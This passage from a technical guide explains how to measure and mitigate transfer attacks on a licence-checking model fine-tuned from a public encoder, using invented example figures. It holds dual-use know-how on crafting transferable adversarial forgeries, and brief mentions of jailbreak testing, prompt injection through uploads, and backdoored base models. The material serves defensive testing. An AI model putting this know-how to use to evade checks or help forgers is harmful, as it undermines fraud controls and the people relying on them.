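The label can also shift responsibility between organisations. NVIDIA would place most responsibility with whoever builds the application, while CERT/CC recommends both adversarial training of the model and ordinary protective measures around it. OWASP advises a system's provider to tell the deploying organisation when the deployer is better placed to apply a control. In the identity case, the encoder's supplier can test and harden the base model and publish the results. The firm has to test its own fine-tuned version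 and decide what else applicants must show before it accepts a licence.

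## Measuring how exposed a fine-tuned model is

The firm can measure how often examples prepared on the public encoder fool its licence checker, but it can't tell from that rate alone whether shared lineage is responsible. Some of the same scans might also have fooled the checker with random noise added, or with alterations prepared on an encoder unrelated to the firm's. The test therefore needs several comparisons, all at the same perturbation budget.

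### The procedure

1. Record the lineage: the supplier, the exact version and checksum of the base model, any adapters, and which weights the firm retrained.
2. Choose inputs that the fine-tuned model gets right.
3. Fix an attack and a budget, and craft adversarial examples on the base model without looking at the fine-tuned model's answers.
4. Run the examples on the fine-tuned model and count the wrong answers.
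5. Replace the alterations with random noise of the same size and count again.
6. Craft examples on an unrelated surrogate of the same architecture, with the same attack and budget, and count again.
7. Craft examples on the fine-tuned model itself, with full knowledge of its weights, and count again.

The exact version matters because one name can refer to several sets of weights. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent updates to the ResNet models in torchvision, a widely used software library, made them more robust. A tester who downloads "ResNet-50" today may not get the weights that the firm started from.

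The choice of inputs depends on which mistakes matter. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of a malware detector whose owner may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. The firm should likewise test with forged licences that its checker correctly rejects.

The public encoder doesn't classify licences as "genuine" or "forged", so the attack has to work on its features. Lei and colleagues' method moves a forgery's features towards those of a genuine licence. This suits the checker better than Arakelyan and colleagues' backbone attack, which only pushes the features away from where they started. Because the encoder doesn't classify its inputs, the tester also can't count how many examples fooled the surrogate, so the transfer rate is calculated over all the inputs chosen in step 2.

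Wang and colleagues recommend saving the altered images in a standard format such as PNG or JPG before testing them. Several studies skip this step and test images with decimal pixel values that these formats can't store. The firm should also put the files through its own resizing and compression, as it would with a real upload.

### What each comparison rules out

Suppose the firm tests 1,000 forged scans, all of which the checker rejects before any alteration, and gets these invented results:

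| How the tester altered the scans | Forgeries accepted | What the comparison helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 30 | Any disturbance of this size would fool the checker |
| Attack on an unrelated encoder | 180 | Any encoder of this architecture would serve the forger as well |
| Attack on the base model | 420 | (the result in question) |
| Attack with full knowledge of the checker | 900 | A low transfer rate means that the checker is robust |

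Noise accounts for very little here. The unrelated encoder accounts for more, because models with no shared weights still learn some of the same fragile features. The excess associated with shared lineage is 24 percentage points (42% minus 18%). This excess may not come from shared weights alone, because an unrelated encoder usually also differs from the base model in its pretraining data or method.

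The direct attack, made with full knowledge of the checker, is the baseline for the other three results. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* divides the transfer rate by the direct attack's success rate, which gives 420/900, or 47%, for the base model and 20% for the unrelated encoder. If the direct attack had fooled the checker on only 450 scans, the same 420 would mean that the base model was nearly as useful to a forger as the checker's own weights.

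The 900 is an upper bound only if the direct attack works well. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to check, for each input, whether any of the attacks they tried succeeded. If 20 of the 100 scans that survived the direct attack were accepted after an attack on the base model, the firm should raise the bound to 920. A direct attack that does worse overall than a transferred one needs fixing before anyone relies on the results.

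### How certain the difference is

If the firm treats the two sets of results as independent samples, the 95% interval around the 24 points is

1.96 × √(0.42 × 0.58/1000 + 0.18 × 0.82/1000) ≈ 0.039

or about 4 points either way. But the samples aren't independent, because the firm used the same 1,000 scans twice. Some scans lie close to the checker's decision boundary and are easy to push across it from any surrogate.

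A paired test makes use of this by comparing the two results for each scan. Let b be the number of scans that fooled the checker only when the tester used the base model, and c the number that did so only with the unrelated encoder. Suppose 150 scans worked both ways, so b = 270 and c = 30. The interval becomes

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n ≈ 0.031

with n = 1,000, or about 3 points either way. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results of this kind, looks only at the 300 scans on which the surrogates disagreed. If neither surrogate were better, those scans should split about evenly, and a split of 270 to 30 is far too uneven to be chance. The firm can run this test only if it has kept the result for every scan, not just the totals.

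Neither calculation works if the tester makes many versions of a few scans and counts each version as a separate input. Katzir and Elovici made 100 adversarial versions of each of 1,000 handwritten digits and tried them on 100 networks. The success rates of versions made from the same digit had an average standard deviation of 0.02, compared with 0.18 across the whole collection. The firm would therefore learn little more from a hundred versions of each of ten licences than from one version of each.

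### Why one unrelated surrogate is too few

The interval accounts for random variation in which scans the firm tested, but not in which unrelated encoder it chose, which could easily matter more. In another experiment, Katzir and Elovici trained two surrogates that differed only in their random starting weights. Among examples that fooled at least one of the 100 target networks, the surrogates gave the same untargeted result only 27% of the time. Their attack produces borderline examples, so high-confidence ones would probably give matching results more often.

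Disagreements about single inputs might cancel out over 1,000 scans, but surrogates also differ in overall strength. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, tried 48 image models as both surrogate and target. A few were good surrogates for any target, while one was always poor. Suppose the firm tests five unrelated encoders, and attacks built on them fool the checker on 90, 140, 180, 230 and 310 scans. The excess ranges from 11 to 33 points depending on which encoder the firm compares with its base model, so the firm should report the whole range.

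The firm should also include an encoder whose supplier stopped training early, if it can find one. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) reports that such models make stronger surrogates than fully trained ones, and that a surrogate with the target's architecture and training procedure is not the worst case for the target. Comparing only with fully trained encoders could overstate how much lineage matters.

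The base model might also just be a strong surrogate for any target. To check, the firm could fine-tune one of the unrelated encoders on its own scans and run both sets of examples on the resulting second checker. If lineage explains the difference, the examples made with that encoder should now work better. If the base model's examples still work better, they probably work well on most models.

Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, used a similar comparison to detect stolen models. They trained 18 models derived from a source model and 18 independent ones, and scored each adversarial example by

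score = T_derived × (1 − T_independent)

where each T is the share of that group that gives the intended wrong answer. An example that works on 90% of the derived models and 20% of the independent ones scores 0.72. They found enough examples with scores of at least 0.95 to identify derived models reliably, so transfer that depends on lineage clearly exists. Most of their derived models learned from the source model's answers, though, and didn't start from its weights. They also call the derived models "surrogates", which is almost the reverse of the usual meaning.

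### How such tests mislead

A weak attack makes a model look safer than it is, and the attack's success on the surrogate doesn't reveal the problem. Wang, Ge and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 with a basic iterative method and with GRA, an attack designed to transfer. Both fooled the ResNet-50 more than 97% of the time. With the same surrogate and budget, the basic method fooled another network, Inception-v3, 17.7% of the time, and GRA fooled it 81.9% of the time. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) gives a similar warning about defences. The PixelDefend defence kept 75% accuracy in its original evaluation but less than 10% under stronger attacks. The firm should try several attacks, including at least one designed to survive fine-tuning.

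A large budget causes the opposite error. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* criticises the common practice of testing untargeted attacks at 16/255, because changes that large can damage an image enough to confuse models with no weakness in common. It recommends 4/255 for the main test. The firm could report results at both budgets, since a forger may not care whether the changes are visible.

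Success rates say little unless the tester also reports how much the images changed. Maho and colleagues therefore let the size of the alteration vary and compared the average size D that each kind of attack needed:

T = (D_query − D_transfer) / (D_query − D_full)

D_full applies to an attacker with full knowledge, and D_query to one who uses up to 2,000 queries. A score of 1 means that the transfer attack works as well as the full-knowledge attack, and a score below 0 means that it does worse than the query attack. With a randomly chosen surrogate, the three transfer attacks that Maho and colleagues tested had average scores between −0.72 and −0.12. They excluded surrogates with architectures similar to the target's, so the result doesn't apply to a known base model. The firm could still use the same score to compare its base model with the unrelated encoders.

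Counting inputs that the model already gets wrong distorts the comparison in a less obvious way. Suppose the firm tests 1,100 forgeries, including 100 that the checker accepts unaltered, and those 100 still get through in every test. Both models look more dangerous, because the base model's rate rises from 42% to 47% and the unrelated encoder's from 18% to 25%, but the excess associated with lineage falls from 24 points to 22.

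If the firm's base model has undergone adversarial training, the surrogate's training also matters. Adversarially trained models are more easily fooled by examples from one another than by examples from ordinary surrogates, as *Defense That Attacks* also found. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* covers nine attacks on 181 models and finds that testing only with undefended surrogates can understate the loss of accuracy by a factor of up to 3.73. Comparing an adversarially trained base model with an ordinary encoder would therefore exaggerate the effect of lineage.

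Results also go out of date. If the supplier updates the base model and the firm fine-tunes the new version, the firm has a new checker and should repeat the whole test. If the firm keeps its old checker, the old base model is still the right surrogate, because anyone who saved its weights can still use them. Testing with the updated weights could make the checker look safer than it is. A new fine-tuning run or a stronger published attack is also a reason to test again.

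The procedure needs some changes for the firm's chat assistant. Fine-tuning may have weakened the assistant's refusals, so the tester should first send each harmful request with no jailbreak, and then with random text of the same length as the jailbreak. An attack made with full knowledge of the model is a less dependable upper bound here, since the PGP jailbreaks that Tan and colleagues prepared on base models outperformed GCG prompts prepared on the targets.

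### Cox and Bunzel's proposal

Cox and Bunzel propose a way to choose surrogates and turn the results into an estimate of risk. They argue that nobody can test every possible surrogate and attack, so an organisation should pick surrogates that are likely to expose different weaknesses. It would measure how similar each candidate is to its own model using centred kernel alignment (CKA), the score from 0 to 1 that Klause and Bunzel used, and then:

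- choose at least three surrogates, and preferably five or more;
- include at least one with a similarity of about 0.55 or higher;
- include at least one with a similarity of about 0.35 or lower;
- attack the model with examples from each surrogate before release, and estimate the overall risk by regression, which fits a formula to measured results and uses it to predict others.

They add that each organisation should adjust the thresholds through its own experiments.

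The proposal sensibly requires several surrogates, and choosing them by a rule fixed in advance makes it harder for a tester to pick only those that make the fine-tuned model look safe. Including dissimilar models also makes sense, because some attacks transfer between them.

However, Cox and Bunzel report no experiment that tests the method, and the thresholds come from the 20 networks that Klause and Bunzel compared. The average similarity between those networks was 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so both thresholds are two standard deviations from the average. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, only about 4 of the 190 pairs would reach 0.55. A firm with a short list of candidates might not find one that qualifies.

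The rule has a more serious gap for fine-tuned models, because it doesn't require a test with the model's own base model. A firm could meet the rule by testing three unrelated encoders and omitting the base model, which a forger would download first. If the checker was fine-tuned with a frozen encoder, its encoder layers are identical to the base model's, a far closer match than a threshold of 0.55 implies.

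Similarity is also only a moderate guide to transfer. *Towards Predicting the Success of Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations* (2024) reports a correlation of −0.56 between the distance between two models' features and the success of a one-step attack, which would explain less than a third of the variation. When Maho and colleagues chose surrogates by a similarity measure other than CKA instead of at random, the score of one attack rose from −0.16 to 0.18. Choosing the surrogate whose examples worked best on other available models raised it to 0.38, without any queries to the target. Similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't show when attacks transfer better one way than the other. In Klause and Bunzel's tests, attacks from other networks succeeded 87% of the time on the largest RegNet but 68% on SqueezeNet.

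The regression is the weakest part. Klause and Bunzel's decision tree predicted some attacks well, but for untargeted projected gradient descent and the fast gradient sign method, its squared error was 19% larger than always predicting the average would have given. Those are the kinds of attack someone with a public base model would use. The underlying data also look odd, because direct attacks succeeded about 87% of the time, yet most kinds of attack did better when transferred to other networks, at 89–94%. This may be because the transfer figures include images that the target already misclassified, in which case the tree may have partly learned to predict ordinary errors. Even with clean data, a regression on only three or five surrogates would be very uncertain.

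In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) suggest another way to choose surrogates, which is to group public models by training procedure, such as ordinary or adversarial training, and take one from each group. This method needs no similarity score, but they used it to train a defence, so it is only indirect evidence about testing. They evaluated models against 24 public surrogates and 11 attacks and reported the worst combination, which reduced an ordinary ImageNet model's accuracy from 80.4% to zero. This figure is deliberately cautious, because a real attacker might not find that combination.

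The firm could combine the two approaches by always testing its own base model, adding unrelated encoders from several training procedures, and using CKA only to avoid choosing near-duplicates. It should report the rate for each surrogate and the worst result. A regression estimate of overall risk would be worth adding only after the firm had tested enough models to check the predictions against real results.

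## Choosing mitigations

The firm can choose mitigations once it has measured how often examples from the public encoder fool its checker. Most mitigations address either weaknesses inherited from a genuine base model or tampering with the base model, but not both. Some familiar controls do little about either because they are meant to stop attackers from experimenting on the firm's own system.

### Why limits on queries do little

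Limiting query rates, detecting suspicious series of inputs and hiding confidence scores all make it harder to search for adversarial inputs on the target model, but a transfer attacker searches on a copy of the public encoder. OWASP therefore leaves all three out of its controls for transfer-based evasion. Gradient masking, which makes a model's gradients less useful to an attacker, fails for the same reason.

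A limit on retries still restricts how many finished forgeries one person can submit. In the earlier example, with a 20% chance of success per forgery, allowing three attempts instead of ten would cut the chance of at least one success from 89% to 49%. OWASP also lists access control and monitoring. Requiring verified accounts reduces how many people can upload images, and logging each image and the model version helps the firm investigate afterwards.

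For transfer-based evasion, OWASP adds protection against model theft. This can't protect a public encoder, but it matters for the finished checker. In the invented test results, an attacker with the checker's weights fooled it on 900 of 1,000 scans, compared with 420 for an attacker with only the encoder.

### Starting from a more robust base model

Adversarial training teaches an encoder to produce similar features for an image and its altered versions, which leaves an attacker less to exploit. Zheng and colleagues' attack succeeded less than 30% of the time on models fully fine-tuned from such an encoder, which is direct evidence that this training reduces transfer. If a suitable encoder exists, using it is cheap for the firm because the supplier pays for the adversarial training.

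How much robustness survives depends on the task and how the model is fine-tuned. Nern and colleagues adapted two adversarially trained base models to three tasks and attacked the resulting models directly. Each cell gives percentage accuracy on the original images, then on the altered ones.

| Base model's training images | New task | New head only | Full fine-tuning | Head first, then all weights |
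|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9 / 42.2 | 94.2 / 3.9 | 93.9 / 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Clothing | 84.0 / 56.2 | 95.1 / 40.0 | 95.0 / 36.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 78.5 / 56.8 | 90.1 / 7.5 | 89.2 / 27.1 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 92.4 / 15.8 | 98.6 / 38.4 | 98.5 / 44.5 |
| ImageNet | Clothing | 87.2 / 0.0 | 95.7 / 63.5 | 95.6 / 73.9 |
| ImageNet | Photographs of scenes | 91.2 / 85.3 | 93.9 / 85.8 | 93.9 / 85.9 |

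Compared with training only a new head, retraining all the weights destroyed most of the CIFAR-100 model's robustness on CIFAR-10 and the scenes but greatly improved the ImageNet model's robustness on CIFAR-10 and clothing. No fine-tuning method preserved robustness in every case, so the firm has to test more than one.

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports that vulnerability on ImageNet strongly predicts vulnerability after a user adds a new head. A firm that freezes its encoder could therefore use published ImageNet results to shortlist candidates. The firm should also measure how far attacks shift the features of its own licence scans. Under attack, the ImageNet model's features shifted about 40 times as far on clothing as on ImageNet images, and licence scans may be equally unfamiliar to an encoder.

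A penalty on large weights in the head is easy to add. Nern and colleagues found that it reduced the rise in error under attack in five of six cases, though often only slightly. On clothing images with the ImageNet model, the rise fell from 9.4 to 7.3.

### Adversarial fine-tuning

The firm can also do adversarial training itself. During fine-tuning, it alters each training scan to fool the current model, then trains the model to answer correctly anyway. A common version called TRADES minimises

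L = CE(f(x), y) + β · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′))

where x is the original scan and x′ the altered one. The first term, cross-entropy, penalises wrong answers on the original. The second measures how much the model's output probabilities change when the scan is altered, and β sets the balance.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 1,440 ways of fine-tuning image classifiers for robustness, using 40 base models and six small datasets. Base models with adversarial pretraining were clearly best when little computing power was available for fine-tuning. With more computing power, ordinary pretraining on large labelled collections gave the best results, and adversarial pretraining helped less in larger networks. The TRADES training method did better overall than training on adversarially altered images alone. The tests used direct attacks and common image damage such as blur, so they don't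 measure whether attacks transfer from a base model.

Adversarial training usually runs ten attack steps per image, which makes training take about ten times as much computation. It can also lower accuracy on ordinary images. According to *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, a 2024 method called Gen-AF raised accuracy on adversarial examples made with public encoders from 35.58% to 62.28%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 81.99% to 68.69%. A checker that made 13 more mistakes per 100 ordinary uploads would probably be unusable. OWASP says adversarial training also may not protect against new attack methods.

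### Copying the features without the weights

In *Renofeation*, Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2020) designed a defence against adversarial examples made on a public base model. They found that attacks transferred less often to models whose weights and features had moved further from the base model's. Their method, noisy feature distillation, therefore starts from random weights and trains the new model to imitate the base model's features on the new task's images. To keep the new model from copying those features too closely, it randomly drops 10% of the features during training and averages the weights from many points late in training.

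The attack pushed one of the base model's final features towards an extreme value. Its budget was 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly 13 times a limit of 8/255. The table shows results for ResNet-18 models, averaged over five image datasets. An attack counts as successful only if the model had classified the original image correctly.

| Training method | Accuracy on original images | Attack success |
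|---|---|---|
| New head on a frozen encoder | 77.2% | 92.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.6% | 56.5% |
| Full fine-tuning that keeps the features close to the base model's | 83.0% | 74.3% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 81.7% | 54.7% |
| Random starting weights, no use of the base model | 67.9% | 5.5% |
| Random starting weights, features copied without noise | 81.7% | 31.8% |
| Noisy feature distillation | 81.7% | 6.9% |

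Noisy feature distillation was nearly as hard to fool as training without the base model and almost as accurate as the best fine-tuning. It was clearly less accurate only on dog breeds (78.11% compared with 84.39%). Average attack success was also below 7% on three other network architectures. The comparison with adversarial training was lenient because Chin and colleagues used only three attack steps per image.

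Training from random weights took 90,000 steps, compared with 30,000 for fine-tuning. It also works less well with little data. Its average accuracy was 1.3 percentage points below that of the best fine-tuning when using all the training images, and 2.7 points below when using a third of them.

The main weakness of this evidence is that it rests on one attack, which predates those designed to survive fine-tuning. Lei and colleagues' attack makes a forgery's features resemble those of a genuine licence, and a model that has learned to imitate the encoder on genuine licences might be fooled by the resemblance. The firm should test the defence against such an attack before relying on it. The defence also isn't meant to resist someone who has stolen the checker's weights.

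### Checking or changing each upload

Null labelling adds a "null" answer and trains the model to give it for adversarial examples, which the firm could make using the public encoder. OWASP describes the method as a way to block transfer, but gives no results and lists it among defences against poisoned training data. The model might learn to reject only the kinds of alteration in its training set, and might also reject some genuine scans, so the firm should treat null labelling as an experiment.

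Input distortion means adding noise to an image, smoothing it or compressing it to try to disrupt a precisely calculated alteration. To protect accuracy, OWASP suggests running the model on both the original and the distorted image. If the answers differ greatly, the firm can use the answer for the distorted image and raise an alert. Running the model twice at least doubles the computing per upload. The stranger can also work around the distortion if they guess that the firm compresses its uploads and apply similar compression while searching on the encoder. Random distortions are harder to anticipate, but the firm may have to retrain its model to cope with them.

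Detectors check each upload for signs of deliberate alteration, using either statistical tests or a separate network. Unlike controls that look for a series of queries, they can catch transferred examples, as OWASP notes. However, an attacker may be able to fool both the detector and the classifier, and false alarms can outnumber correct alerts. Suppose the firm receives 10,000 honest uploads and five adversarial ones in a week. A detector that catches 80% of the adversarial uploads and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones would produce four correct alerts and 100 false ones. That might be acceptable if a clerk reviews the flagged uploads, but not if the system rejects them automatically.

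### Adding a model with a different lineage

The firm could build a second checker from an unrelated encoder and accept a licence only if both checkers do. Suppose forgeries made on the first encoder fool the first checker 42% of the time and the second 18% of the time. If the results were independent, both checkers would accept about 8% of the forgeries. But forgeries that fool one model are more likely to fool the other, so the share would probably be between 8% and 18%. It could be higher if the stranger knew both encoders and prepared each forgery on both at once.

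The second checker needs a different base model from the first. OWASP recommends a group of models trained on different parts of the training data as a defence against poisoning, but models fine-tuned from the same encoder would share its natural weaknesses and any backdoor in it.

*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* tests a more elaborate combination of three encoders. Two are public encoders that were pretrained by different methods and then adversarially fine-tuned, and the third is trained only on the user's unaltered images. The system weights their outputs by confidence, and can flag adversarial examples by comparing the confidence of its parts. In tests with encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, average accuracy on unaltered images stayed about the same on two tasks and rose by 10 to 28 percentage points on four others. Much of that gain may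 come from the third encoder, which is trained on the task itself.

In the best case, robustness improved by more than 73%. However, the threat model covers only attackers who would accept any wrong answer, so it excludes forgers, who need a particular one.

Running more models costs more, and requiring them to agree rejects more honest customers. If each checker wrongly rejected 2% of genuine licences independently, the pair would reject about 4%. Sending disagreements to a clerk avoids most of these wrongful rejections.

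### How far secrecy helps

*Principles for the security of machine learning*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends minimising an adversary's knowledge. For transfer, the most useful fact to hide is which encoder the firm used. In experiments by Arakelyan and colleagues, an attacker who had only the encoder did about as well as one who knew nearly everything about the fine-tuning. Hiding the finished model's weights isn't enough, as the experiments on brain recordings in *SW-ProxyCE* showed.

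An outsider may be able to identify the encoder from the model's answers. For language models, Tan and colleagues cite methods that identify the base model with over 90% accuracy. For image classifiers, a forger could test a guess about the encoder with the kind of adversarial examples that Lukas and colleagues used to detect stolen models, though these might work less well on fine-tuned models. A checker that only accepts or rejects also reveals little per upload. The firm might itself reveal the encoder in a job advertisement or a software notice.

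A forger could also try several popular encoders without identifying the right one. Suppose there are 20 candidates, and a forgery succeeds 42% of the time if made on the right encoder and 18% if made on another. If each result is independent, the chance of at least one success is:

| Uploads allowed | Encoder known | Encoder secret, a different guess for each upload |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 19% |
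| 3 | 80% | 47% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 99% |

Keeping the encoder secret helps most when the firm also limits retries. It shouldn't be the main defence, because the firm can't tell when secrecy has failed, and changing the encoder afterwards means fine-tuning and testing again.

### Measures against tampering

A provenance record lists a model's origin, version, lineage, file checksums and training data. OWASP recommends updating it when a new version or dataset arrives. If researchers find a backdoor in an encoder, the firm can use the record to identify which systems to check. The record doesn't prevent attacks by itself, and its reliability depends on the accuracy of the supplier's statements.

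A digital signature lets the firm verify that a file came from a particular supplier and hasn't changed since the supplier signed it. The check takes little effort, but it should cover every file that affects the model's behaviour, including configuration files and the code that runs the model. Like a checksum, a signature can't reveal a backdoor that was in the file before it was signed.

A valid signature does not prevent natural transfer. It confirms that the firm has the same encoder as everyone else, including the stranger, which makes the stranger's copy a suitable surrogate.

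Pruning removes parts of a network that contribute little on ordinary inputs, because a backdoor may depend on those parts. Clean fine-tuning then trains the model on data without the trigger to overwrite any remaining backdoor. OWASP calls the combination fine-pruning. It can reduce accuracy, and an attacker can design a backdoor to survive clean fine-tuning. There is also little reason to expect fine-pruning to stop natural transfer. Fragile features help the model classify ordinary images, so pruning is likely to keep them and clean fine-tuning reinforces their use.

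Selective amnesia trains the model on clean data with random labels so that it forgets both its task and any backdoor. It then restores the task by training on correctly labelled data. OWASP reports that the method needs as little as 0.1% of the original training data and that, on handwritten digits, it was about 30 times faster than training from scratch. These figures may not apply to a firm with a downloaded encoder, which may have neither the original data nor suitable labels.

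The firm can also check uploads for backdoor triggers. STRIP, another method that OWASP describes, randomly disturbs an input and flags it if the model's answer stays suspiciously stable, because a trigger tends to force the same answer each time. The input distortion test for adversarial examples instead flags inputs whose answer changes, so a firm worried about both problems needs both tests.

### OWASP's measures for transfer learning attacks

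Singh and colleagues list five measures under ML07. The table assesses them for a firm that downloads its base model.

| Measure | Against a tampered base model | Against natural transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor and update training datasets | Helps the supplier keep out poisoned data, but the firm can check only its own fine-tuning data | No |
| Use secure and trusted training datasets | The same, so the firm depends on its choice of supplier | No |
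| Isolate models, for example by separating training from deployment | Makes it harder to alter a model inside the firm, but doesn't stop the firm from importing a bad one | No |
| Use differential privacy | Very little | No |
| Perform regular security audits | Only if the auditors check the base model's origin and look for backdoors | Only if the audit includes a transfer test |

Differential privacy is the oddest item on the list. It limits how much one training record can change the result of training. If two datasets D and D′ differ in one record, the training method M must satisfy

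P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

for every set of possible results S. With ε = 1, adding one record can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely. For k records the factor becomes e^(kε), so with the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used, the guarantee would be meaningless. The firm could use differential privacy to protect the people whose licences it trains on, but that is a different problem.

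None of the five measures involves verifying the base model itself. Under ML06, Singh and colleagues advise checking digital signatures, though for software packages, and under ML01 they recommend adversarial training, robust models and input validation. A firm that uses their list should therefore combine the five measures with the advice in those two entries.

### What only the supplier can do

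The firm can't protect an encoder's weights or training data before it downloads the encoder. OWASP leaves that protection to the supplier, along with secure development of the model. Only the supplier can build adversarial training into the original pretraining, and one improved encoder could help every system later built on it. Existing systems would benefit only after their owners rebuilt them on the new encoder.

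A supplier could also withhold the weights and offer the encoder only as an online service. This would deprive attackers of an exact surrogate, but customers would be less able to inspect or retrain the model, and adversarial examples made on other encoders might still transfer. For public encoders, asking the supplier for robustness results, exact version numbers and notice of newly discovered attacks is more practical. OWASP suggests covering security practices and liability in the contract, though a free download may not include such terms.

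### Limiting the harm of a wrong answer

Every defence of the model will miss some attacks, so the firm should decide what a single wrong answer can do. If the checker's approval opens an account immediately, one accepted forgery is enough to open a fraudulent account. If the firm also confirms the licence number, name and date of birth with the issuing authority, altered pixels won't help the forger pass that second check. If the second check caught nine in ten of the forgeries that the model accepts, a 42% success rate would fall to 4.2%. It would work equally well against forgers who use masks or cropping. It wouldn't catch a forger who put their own photograph on a real person's licence, unless the authority also returned the photograph.

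A clerk can also help, because an alteration too small for a person to notice won't make a crude forgery more convincing to the clerk. OWASP warns that people tire of approving mostly harmless cases, so the clerk should see only doubtful or high-value uploads.

For the chat assistant, OWASP advises assuming that some prompt injections will succeed and giving the system only the permissions it needs. The assistant that summarises documents should not be able to approve applications. A malicious line in an upload could then cause a false summary, but it could lead to an account being opened only if a clerk trusted the summary without checking the document.

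### Choosing measures for the licence checker

The firm could combine these measures in the following order:

1. Confirm the licence details with the issuing authority where possible, before approval has any effect. This comes first because it works however the forger fooled the model.
2. Record the encoder's lineage and verify its signature or checksum. This costs little, but the firm should count it only as a control against tampering.
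3. Compare several encoders, including an adversarially trained one. Fine-tune each by more than one method, then choose on the basis of transfer tests and the number of genuine licences wrongly rejected.
4. If too many forgeries still get through, try adversarial fine-tuning and noisy feature distillation. Adversarial fine-tuning suits a firm that also fears direct attacks. Noisy feature distillation had the better result against examples from the base model, but the evidence for it is narrower.
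5. Build a second checker from an unrelated encoder if the remaining risk justifies the cost, and send disagreements to a clerk.
6. Allow each verified applicant about three attempts before a clerk takes over. This limits how many prepared forgeries one person can try.

The firm can hide confidence scores and keep its choice of encoder private, since both are easy to do, but these measures shouldn't lower its estimate of transfer risk much. It can leave out null labelling until somebody shows it works on a similar task. Pruning and selective amnesia are worth considering only if the firm suspects a backdoor and can't replace the encoder with one from a supplier it trusts.
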